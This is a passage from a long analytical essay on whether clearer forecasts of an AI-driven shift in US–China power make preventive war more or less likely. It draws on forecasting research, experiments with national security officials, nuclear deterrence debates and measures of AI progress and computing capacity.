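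The finding about retaliation is hard to apply to the United States and China. The targets in the study had no nuclear weapons, and an attacker willing to accept conventional retaliation may not be willing to risk losing its own cities.

### The record of proliferation forecasts

*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures to predict nuclear programmes, describes how the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. On that record, leaders can't correct forecasts by moving every predicted date in the same direction. They could if the errors were consistent, for example by adding two years to each date if past bombs had always arrived two years late.

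A researcher writing for Good Authority used government archives to compare how well American, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes. Since the Second World War, there have been both exaggerated alarms and unwelcome surprises. The article was a response to a report that President Trump had been told he would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's development of a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. North Korea tested intercontinental-range missiles during his first year in office.

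Because forecasts err in both directions, leaders should treat a predicted date as the middle of a wide range. But forecasters can improve with practice. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* scores assessments country by country and examines several possible reasons they became more accurate. Only testable assessments count towards such a score, so analysts who write vaguely enough avoid being marked wrong. Nuclear analysts have also had many programmes to learn from since the 1940s, and a nuclear test usually settles whether a state can build a bomb. Nobody has yet seen a state gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, so forecasters have no past cases to practise on.

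Such forecasts are hard to score even with complete records, because a forecast can change what happens. Suppose an agency predicts that a rival will build a nuclear bomb within five years, the government responds with sanctions, and the rival gives up its program. The forecast looks like an overestimate, but it might have come true if nobody had acted on it. Some of the apparent overestimates may therefore be successful warnings.

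### How officials react to numbers

Intelligence agencies often prefer words such as "likely" to percentages, partly because they fear that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 national security officials enrolled at two American military colleges. Most were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilian officials or foreign officers. They also surveyed about 3,000 members of the public online.

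In the first experiment, participants read about a possible military operation and rated, on seven-point scales, their support for it and their support for waiting for more information. Half saw the odds in words and half as percentages. In one version, intelligence analysts thought it "likely", or 65% likely, that the Islamic State group was holding three American hostages in a particular compound. If they were there, special forces were "very likely", or 80% likely, to bring them out alive.

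Reading percentages instead of words made officials less willing to approve this raid. At one college, average support for the raid was 5.33 among officials who read words and 4.52 among those who read percentages. Support for waiting was higher with percentages, at 4.11 compared with 3.14. At the other college, officials who read percentages also supported the raid less, by 0.92 points.

The effect was much weaker elsewhere. The second group of officials also considered a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency, and read more and less favourable versions of each scenario. Averaged over all of these, percentages lowered their support by only 0.10 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Support among members of the public fell by more, 0.45 points on average, and that fall was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that percentages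 don't generally push officials into action, but weaker evidence that they make officials cautious.

### Why a precise number might produce caution

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect. Numbers may make it easier to combine risks. The raid succeeds only if the hostages are in the compound and the soldiers can rescue them, and the chance of both is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. "Likely" and "very likely" sound much better than 52%. Numbers might have the same effect in an AI forecast. In step two, three conditions that were each 70% likely gave only a 34% chance that a rival would both gain an advantage and use it.

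The percentages may also have conveyed worse odds than the words. The verbal version of the raid described harm to innocent civilians as "unlikely", while the numerical version gave it a 35% chance. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Participants saw a scale that placed the words in order, which may have reduced the difference. Still, some may have become more cautious because the percentages made the raid look more dangerous.

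A third possibility is that people distrust decisions based on numbers. Confusion seems a less likely explanation, because participants who saw numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

The reason matters for preventive war. If numbers help leaders notice how a strike could fail, they should discourage reckless strikes. But a leader who fears a rival's rise may think waiting is riskier than striking, and a precise estimate of that danger could make a strike look like the cautious choice. The experiment did not test this case, because none of its operations was a response to a future shift in power.

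### When officials produce the numbers

In a second experiment from the same study, the 208 officials at one college and about 1,500 members of the public gave their own estimates on 35 questions about world affairs, using either percentages or seven verbal categories. Most questions had a known answer, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and only five were about the future.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better. A person who gives 90% to a true statement scores 0.01, and one who gives 90% to a false statement scores 0.81. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words. Other ways of converting words into numbers reduced this difference to between 6% and 11%.

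People who used percentages did worse because they made more extreme estimates. Officials' answers were on average 26 points away from 50% when they used percentages, compared with 19 when they used words. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the least accurate participants. Among those who scored better than the median, the difference between words and percentages was not statistically significant.

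A seven-point exaggeration can be enough to change a decision. In step two, the declining state switches from peace to war when the chance of a large shift passes about 64%, so an analyst who would have conveyed 60% in words but writes 67% as a number could lead the state to attack. Receiving a number might also make the same leaders more cautious. The two experiments measured these effects separately, so they can't show which would be stronger in a real government.

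Overconfidence is common among officials even without this comparison. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) studied 1,894 officials and found that they were overconfident, but that two minutes of training improved their judgements. Friedman assessed many estimates together because a general who gives a 70% chance of victory and then loses may just have been unlucky. Professional analysts may be different. The 2017 study cites research on a large set of real intelligence estimates, which were on the whole slightly too cautious.

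Going back to words instead of percentages would also lose useful information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and found that rounding precise percentages to broader categories made the forecasts less accurate. The tournament forecasters had practised and received scores on their predictions, which may explain why their precision was more useful than that of officials answering a single survey. This suggests that governments would do better to train forecasters before asking them for numbers.

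### How confidence affects acting and waiting

An agency can also become more confident without changing its estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" can refer to how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree about the estimate, or how likely the estimate is to change with further study.

The last of these is easy to overlook. In 2010 President Obama's advisers thought Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan, and Obama asked them to collect more evidence. By the following spring, they had run out of good ways to do so. The evidence was still circumstantial, and advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there were as far apart as 60% and 95%. But more waiting was unlikely to settle the matter, and bin Laden might leave in the meantime, so Obama ordered the raid.

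Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these distinctions on 223 officials at the US National War College. Each official considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and restrictions on air travel in response to a possible plot. The researchers randomly varied the stated probability by 15 percentage points, along with each of the three kinds of confidence. The table, from the supporting material for *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, shows the resulting changes on seven-point scales.

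| Change in the intelligence | Support for acting | Support for gathering more information | Belief that the action would be hard to defend publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points more favourable to acting | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| More reliable evidence | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Less disagreement among analysts | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.38 |
| Further study unlikely to change the estimate | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.14 |

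The effect of reliable evidence on support for acting narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the last figure in the bottom row is also too small to distinguish from zero. If the effects simply add up, improving all three kinds of confidence would raise support for acting by 0.91 points, slightly more than a 15-point rise in probability would. It would reduce support for waiting by 1.33 points, more than twice as much as the rise in probability would.

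Officials were least willing to wait for more information when analysts agreed and expected to learn little more. Average support for gathering information was 4.31 in that case and between 5.0 and 5.3 in the other combinations. Disagreement among analysts therefore made officials want to wait even when they had been told they would learn little by waiting.

In the worked examples, a leader who can't wait considers only the probability, but these officials also cared how good the evidence was. Reliable evidence did the most to make an action seem easier to defend in public, which fits President Bush's worry about political cover over Syria. A government could therefore become more willing to strike after its agencies found better evidence, even if their probability estimate stayed the same.

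Here, greater confidence made officials readier to act, whereas in the experiment with percentages, a more precise number sometimes made them hesitate. A forecast of a rival's AI programme could become more precise and more confident at the same time, for example if a spy's report let an agency replace "likely" with a firmly held 65%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that a survey can't reproduce the pressures of a real decision, and that they had to guess how strongly to word each change. Their participants also decided alone and within minutes, while leaders argue with advisers and can ask for another assessment. So the sizes of the effects are less reliable than their directions.

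### The test that nobody has run

None of these studies tests how two nuclear powers act when they share a forecast of a power shift caused by a general technology. The laboratory game comes closest to testing a shared forecast, but its players faced fixed odds and small losses. The surveys asked officials on one side about a hidden hostage or a suspected terrorist, and no rival government could respond by offering a deal or hiding its programme.

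Nuclear-armed states have hardly ever fought each other, so there are too few cases to estimate how expected decline affects the risk of war between them. Researchers could estimate the effect from nineteenth-century wars, but they would have to assume that leaders weigh a nuclear war in the same way. Nuclear programmes are also a poor match for AI, which has far more uses than a bomb.

Researchers could run a better experiment by giving American and Chinese officials the same forecast of an AI shift, varying how wide its range of dates was, and telling only some of them that the other side had seen it. Some groups could then negotiate limits on the programme, while others could choose only between striking and waiting. If a narrower forecast increased strikes only in the groups that couldn't negotiate, that would be direct evidence that its effect depends on what the two sides can bargain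 over.

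## Step six: estimate how large, fast and foreseeable the AI shift is

The numbers in the earlier steps are invented. For the United States and China in December 2026, an analyst can replace some of them, such as each country's computing power, with good estimates. Estimates of others, especially how much military power AI would bring, are still close to guesswork.

The analyst also has to decide which country is the declining state. American companies have the best models and most of the chips, so a sudden AI-driven shift would mainly threaten China. But the United States would be the declining state if it expected to lose its lead. Burdette and Demelash consider war more likely in that case.

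### Would nuclear deterrence survive AGI?

As step three noted, Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He starts from Thomas Schelling's point that a nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which makes relative strength matter much less. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To end mutual vulnerability, AGI would have to let a state either destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop practically all of them from reaching their targets.

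A surprise attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time, with thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as planned. Even a low failure rate could ruin it. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all, if the failures were independent.

Nobody could test such an attack either. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day, but a disarming strike would happen once. A simulation could produce a probability of success, but there would be no real data to check it against. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader a reliable estimate.

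The weaker state could also take countermeasures without AGI. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, or hide weapons on the seabed or inside its rival's country. If the rival built a near-perfect missile defence, the weaker state could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs in. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A cyberattack might disable the command system, but probably only for a while, so the rival would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government.

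Fearon admits that AGI might make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed. States would respond by strengthening their forces, which would be expensive and could itself be dangerous. His argument therefore applies best to a state that has time to adapt.

### The case that a lead could be decisive

If AI greatly speeds up science, the weaker state might not have that time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which rely on being hard to find.

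Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that countries could move their missile submarines to large inland lakes, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces. That might work, but probably not at short notice. An attacker with a breakthrough in sensing would also still have to find the mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons. Fearon's argument therefore seems stronger against a single breakthrough than against many arriving within a few years.

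Pruet and colleagues argue that a country behind in AI loses more by attacking than by waiting if the gains from AI come gradually, but may prefer to attack if AI suddenly brings a decisive advantage. They don't predict whether the gains will be gradual or sudden.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more confident that the shift will be large. Its *2028* (2026) says that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. The paper argues for policies that would keep the United States ahead of China, some of which would benefit Anthropic. Its forecast is better evidence of what American leaders are hearing than of what AI would do in a war.

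### Gains on the battlefield

A state could gain from AI in a conventional war even if nuclear deterrence survived, but Fearon thinks these gains are easy to overstate. A brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until factories can build the drones and soldiers have learned to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it.

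Fearon also expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to cross ground where better sensors and weapons can find them. Cyberattacks could make both sides less sure that their own systems would work, and so less willing to start a war.

Early users of a technology sometimes gain territory, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon expects AI to bring similar gains against countries without nuclear weapons, or in places that a nuclear power does not consider vital. His main exception is a state that could shut down its rival's military communications while protecting its own, which might give it a large but brief advantage. He also worries that China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

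### The running example with a costlier war

If Fearon is right, two inputs to the running example change. War does more damage, and the declining state can expect better terms in a later peace, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities doesn't have to accept every demand.

The original example set each side's cost of war at 1, a tenth of everything at stake. The table shows how the strike threshold changes if war costs more. The middle column assumes the declining state gets the best terms its rival would tolerate after the shift, and the last assumes the rising state dictates terms.

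| Cost of war to each side | Threshold with the best terms | Threshold with dictated terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 3 | No shift is large enough | 0.52 |
| 6 | No shift is large enough | No shift is large enough |

With the best terms and a cost of 3, fighting now is worth 3, while peace is worth 3.7 even if the state would certainly lose any later war.

The last column shows that the prospect of a destructive war does not always keep the peace. If the rising state would dictate terms, a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 justifies a strike even when the damage from war is 3 for each side. Fearon's argument supports using the middle column when vital interests are at stake. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state with a weaker army can hold out if it cares more about the outcome, but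 it may have to accept worse terms over less important territory.

This result does not apply to sabotage that involves little loss for the attacker, because the attacker avoids the losses of a war. Suppose each side would lose 3 in a war, but the declining state can sabotage the rival's programme at a loss of 0.5. If the sabotage is certain to work and stay secret, it is worthwhile whenever it would prevent a fall of more than about 6 percentage points. If it had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war, the fall would have to exceed about 12 points.

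A leader may also fear something worse than losing everything in dispute, such as foreign rule. Suppose the declining state would have no chance of winning a later war, and fighting now would remove the danger of foreign rule. At a war cost of 3, it attacks if the extra harm from foreign rule exceeds 0.7. But a nuclear war could easily cost much more than 3. If it cost each side 10, as much as the entire stake, the extra harm would have to exceed 14.

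### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At that pace, the longest horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks.

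The research group Epoch AI tracks progress more broadly with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. According to the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high. Epoch had earlier found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so this release brought about four months of progress at that rate.

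AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of this inside Anthropic. According to the study, capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

Foreign governments would find this estimate hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. A spy who stole the full report would therefore see the redacted evidence but still share Anthropic's uncertainty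 about it.

### The computing gap

Computing power is easier to predict than what AI will be able to do, because large data centres take years to build and are visible in satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses the number and size of rooftop cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its computers could use. Blurred fans and water vapour in the images showed which buildings were running.

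Huawei's Horinger site has the estimated computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate's range is 36,000 to 141,000, so there is a lot of doubt about what is inside even a building that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, when a building already under construction should open. Outsiders therefore have more than a year's notice of that increase.

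Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the overall American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. The American lead in AI models is much smaller. Wang estimates it at six to nine months, and Mahmood's testimony to Congress cites an Epoch analysis that found an average lead of seven months since 2023. Parrack warns that China could erase much of this lead overnight by stealing American models or training its own on their outputs.

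The computing gap will probably last for several years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. In the same forecast, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, say China is also expanding its electricity supply quickly, which could help it narrow the gap.

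American policy could change the forecast more than any of these trends. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. In November the United States instead moved to cut off China's access to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Much of the shift is therefore endogenous, in step three's terms, and Beijing has to predict Washington's decisions to predict the shift.

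### From test scores to national power

None of these measures forecasts power. To get from a test score to p2, the declining state's later chance of winning, an analyst has to estimate how much better a model with a higher score is at real work, what weapons or economic growth that work would produce, and how those weapons or that growth would affect a war.

Test scores are already an unreliable guide to real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities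 accelerated?* that the recent speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check. Military strategy involves a lot of such work, since nobody can be sure that a war plan is good until it is used in a war.

Scores also can't measure how much better one model is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can rank models, but that a small rise in score might bring a very large gain in ability or hardly any. Beating the record on Epoch's index by five points could therefore have very different effects on national power.

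The effect of computing power is uncertain too. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because labs can't divide research perfectly among more machines. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether ten times a rival's computing power would bring decisively faster discoveries. They suggest measuring how much AI output a country can produce and how quickly it could redirect its computers in an emergency. A country with fewer chips might do better in a crisis if its armed forces could start using them sooner.

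Better forecasts of AI progress may therefore matter less than better forecasts of its military effects. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of reaching a certain level of ability and, if it does, a 30% chance of reducing the declining state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.1. The average p2 is then about 0.47. If forecasters become certain that AI will reach that level, the average falls only to 0.45. If they instead find that the chance of the military effect is 60%, the average falls to 0.33, just below the original threshold, and the state strikes. At a war cost of 2, neither finding would lead to a strike if the declining state could expect the best terms.

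### How far forecasters disagree about dates

Some forecasters think very powerful AI could arrive within months. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz extrapolates that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better successors, may be less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit a bottleneck. In 2025, Brundage predicted in Kreps and colleagues that AI could do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

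Others expect AI to be a "normal technology" that improves gradually. Forecasters also mean different things by powerful AI, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. These dates are forecasts of powerful AI, and military power would probably shift later because armed forces need time to adopt new technology.

Pruet and colleagues write that much of the argument about timing is now between two years and ten. They think the difference matters little, because security institutions change too slowly to be ready in either case. But it could determine whether a government strikes. In the worked example of step four, a state that expects the shift in two years on average strikes immediately, while one that expects it in ten waits.

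### What officials expect

Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 people, mostly former American officials and leaders of US national laboratories. None was confident they could predict the future of AI and international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, described the problem as "massive uncertainty". He said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

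One interviewee thought officials had enough information but did not feel in their gut that AI was powerful. If that is common, a more precise forecast may have little effect until officials have used the systems themselves. The interviews are weak evidence of what governments expect, because OpenAI chose the participants, most no longer held office, and none were Chinese officials.

The paper suggests that disagreement among experts may have created a period of "false stability", in which governments put off costly preparations. Leaders who seem calm may be undecided, and clear evidence of a large shift could change their behaviour quickly.

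China's leaders seem less focused on AGI than many people in Washington. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). IAPS also found scepticism about superintelligence among influential people in China. But a government's stated goal is an imperfect guide to what its leaders fear a rival might achieve.

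Suppose China is the declining state in the running example, and its leaders see a 10% chance that American AI will reduce China's chance of winning from 0.6 to zero. Their average estimate of China's chance of winning is then 0.54. If they expected China to get the best possible terms after the shift, a war costing each side 1 would seem worthwhile only if they put the chance of this drop above 43%. If war cost each side 2, the threshold would be 78%.

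## Apply the steps to the dispute over clarity and ambiguity in the AI race

People who study the AI race disagree about whether governments would be safer with a clear view of what is coming. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy. He asks whether they should tell leaders in detail how powerful AI may become, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability once they arrive. The answer depends on what leaders would learn, because learning of a large shift that nobody can stop may give them a reason to attack.

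### Would fast, visible progress calm both sides?

In the first contribution to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks ambiguity is the main danger. She starts from the security dilemma described by political scientist Robert Jervis, in which a state that can't tell whether a rival's build-up is defensive may arm in response, as in step two, or even strike early to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Kreps thinks the risk is greatest in a "pre-AGI zone", when states are deeply unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. As a precedent, she cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

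Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, although systems with some of its properties may come sooner. She argues that rapid progress would be safer than slow progress, provided governments and rival companies can watch it. She says published test results, signs of how much computing power developers use, and basic disclosures about their models would be enough, and she does not ask for open code or inspections.

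This argument is mainly about private information, and the earlier steps support it on that point. Suppose secrecy leads the declining state in the running example to believe there is a 70% chance that its odds of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Its expected odds are then 0.32, so it strikes. If the rising state's scientists know the odds will fall only to 0.45, and can show it, disclosure prevents the war. But disclosure can't prevent a war if the odds really will fall to 0.2, and in step five it caused one.

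Speeding up AI progress is harder to defend. In step one, the same loss of power caused war when it happened in one year but not when it took two. Faster progress shortens the ambiguous period, but it also leaves less time to compensate the declining state. Suppose misjudgement during that period creates a 1% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 10% over ten years and 3% over three. Shortening the period from ten years to three is then safer only if it adds less than about a 7% chance of war from a shift too sudden for the states to reach a settlement. Nobody has good estimates of either risk. Many forecasters also now expect AGI much sooner than Kreps did, so the ambiguous period may be short even if nobody tries to shorten it.

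Kreps acknowledges that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress may fall behind one that does not. China, for example, might think secrecy gives it an advantage in a crisis. Step five suggests that the problem is worst in the cases that matter most, when the coming shift is large, because a rising state then loses most from disclosure. A rival that understands this may treat silence as a sign that a large shift is coming.

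Kreps also hopes that AGI will improve forecasts. For example, it could trace the effects of sanctions or a blockade and estimate how an adversary would interpret a military move. If rival governments built simulators to common standards, they might at least agree on an action's likely effects. Kreps writes that "aligning forecasts becomes more important than aligning intentions." Karl Mueller, in the same volume, expects that decisions to go to war will be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because so many factors matter and there are few past cases. The best simulators would also arrive with AGI, after the period that Kreps fears most.

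Agreeing on a forecast would not solve a commitment problem either. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments and monitor arms control agreements, which would help more.

### A state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail

Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks speed is itself a danger. If a state believes its rival will soon have AI that can neutralise its nuclear weapons, he writes, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even if the state's information is incomplete. He calls this pre-emptive war, but by Levy's definition it is preventive. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

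Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI does not rule out preventive war if leaders disbelieve it. Suppose a nuclear war would do each side 10 units of harm, equal to the value of everything in dispute, and that losing its deterrent would expose the declining state to foreign rule, a further harm of 50. If a strike were certain to remove that danger, the state would have a reason to attack once it put the chance of losing its deterrent above 28%. A government could reach that estimate on poor evidence. If the strike had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would be 56%, so leaders who find the forecast convincing enough to act on may still hold back because they doubt a strike would work.

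Such a government might be calmed by proof that its submarines would stay hidden, but it might attack if it had proof that a rival could soon track them. Both kinds of proof would be forecasts of what AI will do in war. A more exact date for AGI would not show whether a rival could track the submarines.

Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so fast that people can't stop the escalation. Forecasts of national power have little bearing on that danger, because no leader would have decided to fight.

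Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, ways to verify that countries follow them, and incentives to take part. The security standards could make rivals less visible to each other. He suggests that the United States and China might both gain if each protected its leading AI projects well, even against the other, because this would keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states. But if American companies fixed the weak security that IAPS describes and disclosed nothing in exchange, China would know less about their progress and find it harder to catch up by stealing models. In the terms of step three, China's detection rate would fall while the shift it expected would grow.

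### When uncertainty restrains and when it provokes

Mueller argues that the AI race can cause a war that would not otherwise happen only if leaders become more interested in using force and deterrence then fails. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks it would take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. But he gives more weight to what leaders believe about this than to the facts. According to the RAND abstract mentioned near the start, uncertainty might either strengthen or restrain the urge to strike. By the rule from step two, it restrains calm leaders but not alarmed ones, from whom it may only hide good news.

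China's leaders may be in the calm group. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to be better at putting it to use. Sabotage would then make little sense, because it would damage the research that China hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the leading state would also have less reason to take dramatic action, because it would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last. In both cases, clear evidence of a decisive and lasting lead could weaken the restraint.

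For this reason, Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to oversell how much AGI will add to its military power when its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has limited influence over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to encourage investment with bold predictions. The predictions they make to investors also reach Beijing.

A government that played down the technology but acted as though it were decisive would not reassure a rival for long. Mueller expects foreign observers to believe actions over words when the two conflict. They also tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions, so restraint may earn less trust than the size of the sacrifice would suggest.

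Mueller also advises protecting AI projects, threatening to punish attackers, and reassuring rivals. These aims can conflict. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to show that it means no harm. Hiding a facility protects it from attack but also creates the ambiguity that Kreps wants to end. Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but more capable. Mueller therefore favours measures that protect a programme without threatening anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace a secret attack to its source.

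### When the odds of attack are highest

Burdette and Demelash, quoted by Clark, offer four variables for comparing these claims: what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well various preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting. The same forecast can therefore alarm one government and leave another calm. In 1914, Moltke's belief that war was inevitable made the expected power shift more alarming to him.

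Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios for preventive attack and judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their working paper, finds the odds highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think that whoever gets AGI first will keep its lead. These judgements are based on theory and history, since there has never been an AGI race to measure.

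The reasons for racing to build superintelligence can also give a rival reason to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival that expects to lose the race has a strong reason to stop it by force. An American official who repeats the first assumption to win funding is also telling China what it stands to lose.

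In the running example, whether the declining state attacks can depend on how long its rival's lead lasts. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.2 next year, but it expects to catch up eventually and return to 0.6. While it is behind, it gets three tenths of the region's income. Peace is worth more to it than the 5 it could get from war if it will be behind for nine years or less, but it attacks if it will be behind for ten or more.

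This assumes that the leading state lets its rival catch up, but it may not. While ahead, it would win a war with probability 0.8. One year before that probability drops back to 0.4, fighting is worth 7 to it and the best possible peace only 5.5, so it has a reason to attack. A temporary lead therefore makes the trailing state less likely to start a war but can make the leading state more likely to start one. If the declining state foresees that attack, it has a reason to strike before it falls behind.

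This may help explain why Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The table uses the original assumptions from step one but changes how strong the state is today.

| Chance of winning today | Strike threshold for next year | Fall that justifies a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 22 points |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 23 points |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 26 points |
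| 0.4 | 0.12 | 28 points |
| 0.25 | None | No fall is large enough |

The size of the fall that justifies a strike is nearly the same for strong and weak states, but a strong state has further to fall and gains more from fighting now. A state whose chance of winning is below 0.29 gains so little from war that no forecast would justify one. If AGI gave its first owner a large military advantage, that owner would resemble the states in the top rows, and a state trying to stop a stronger rival would resemble those in the bottom rows. A weak state might still choose sabotage, since it could gain from sabotage without winning a war.

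Clark concludes that the risk depends largely on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that the technology will transform the world. That is true for a government that is calm because it doubts this. But a convinced leader who expects the benefits to spread slowly, or to reach both countries at about the same time, has much less reason to attack than one who expects the winner to take everything. Clark similarly notes that slow diffusion would let leaders feel they had time to catch up.

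### Does disbelief keep the peace?

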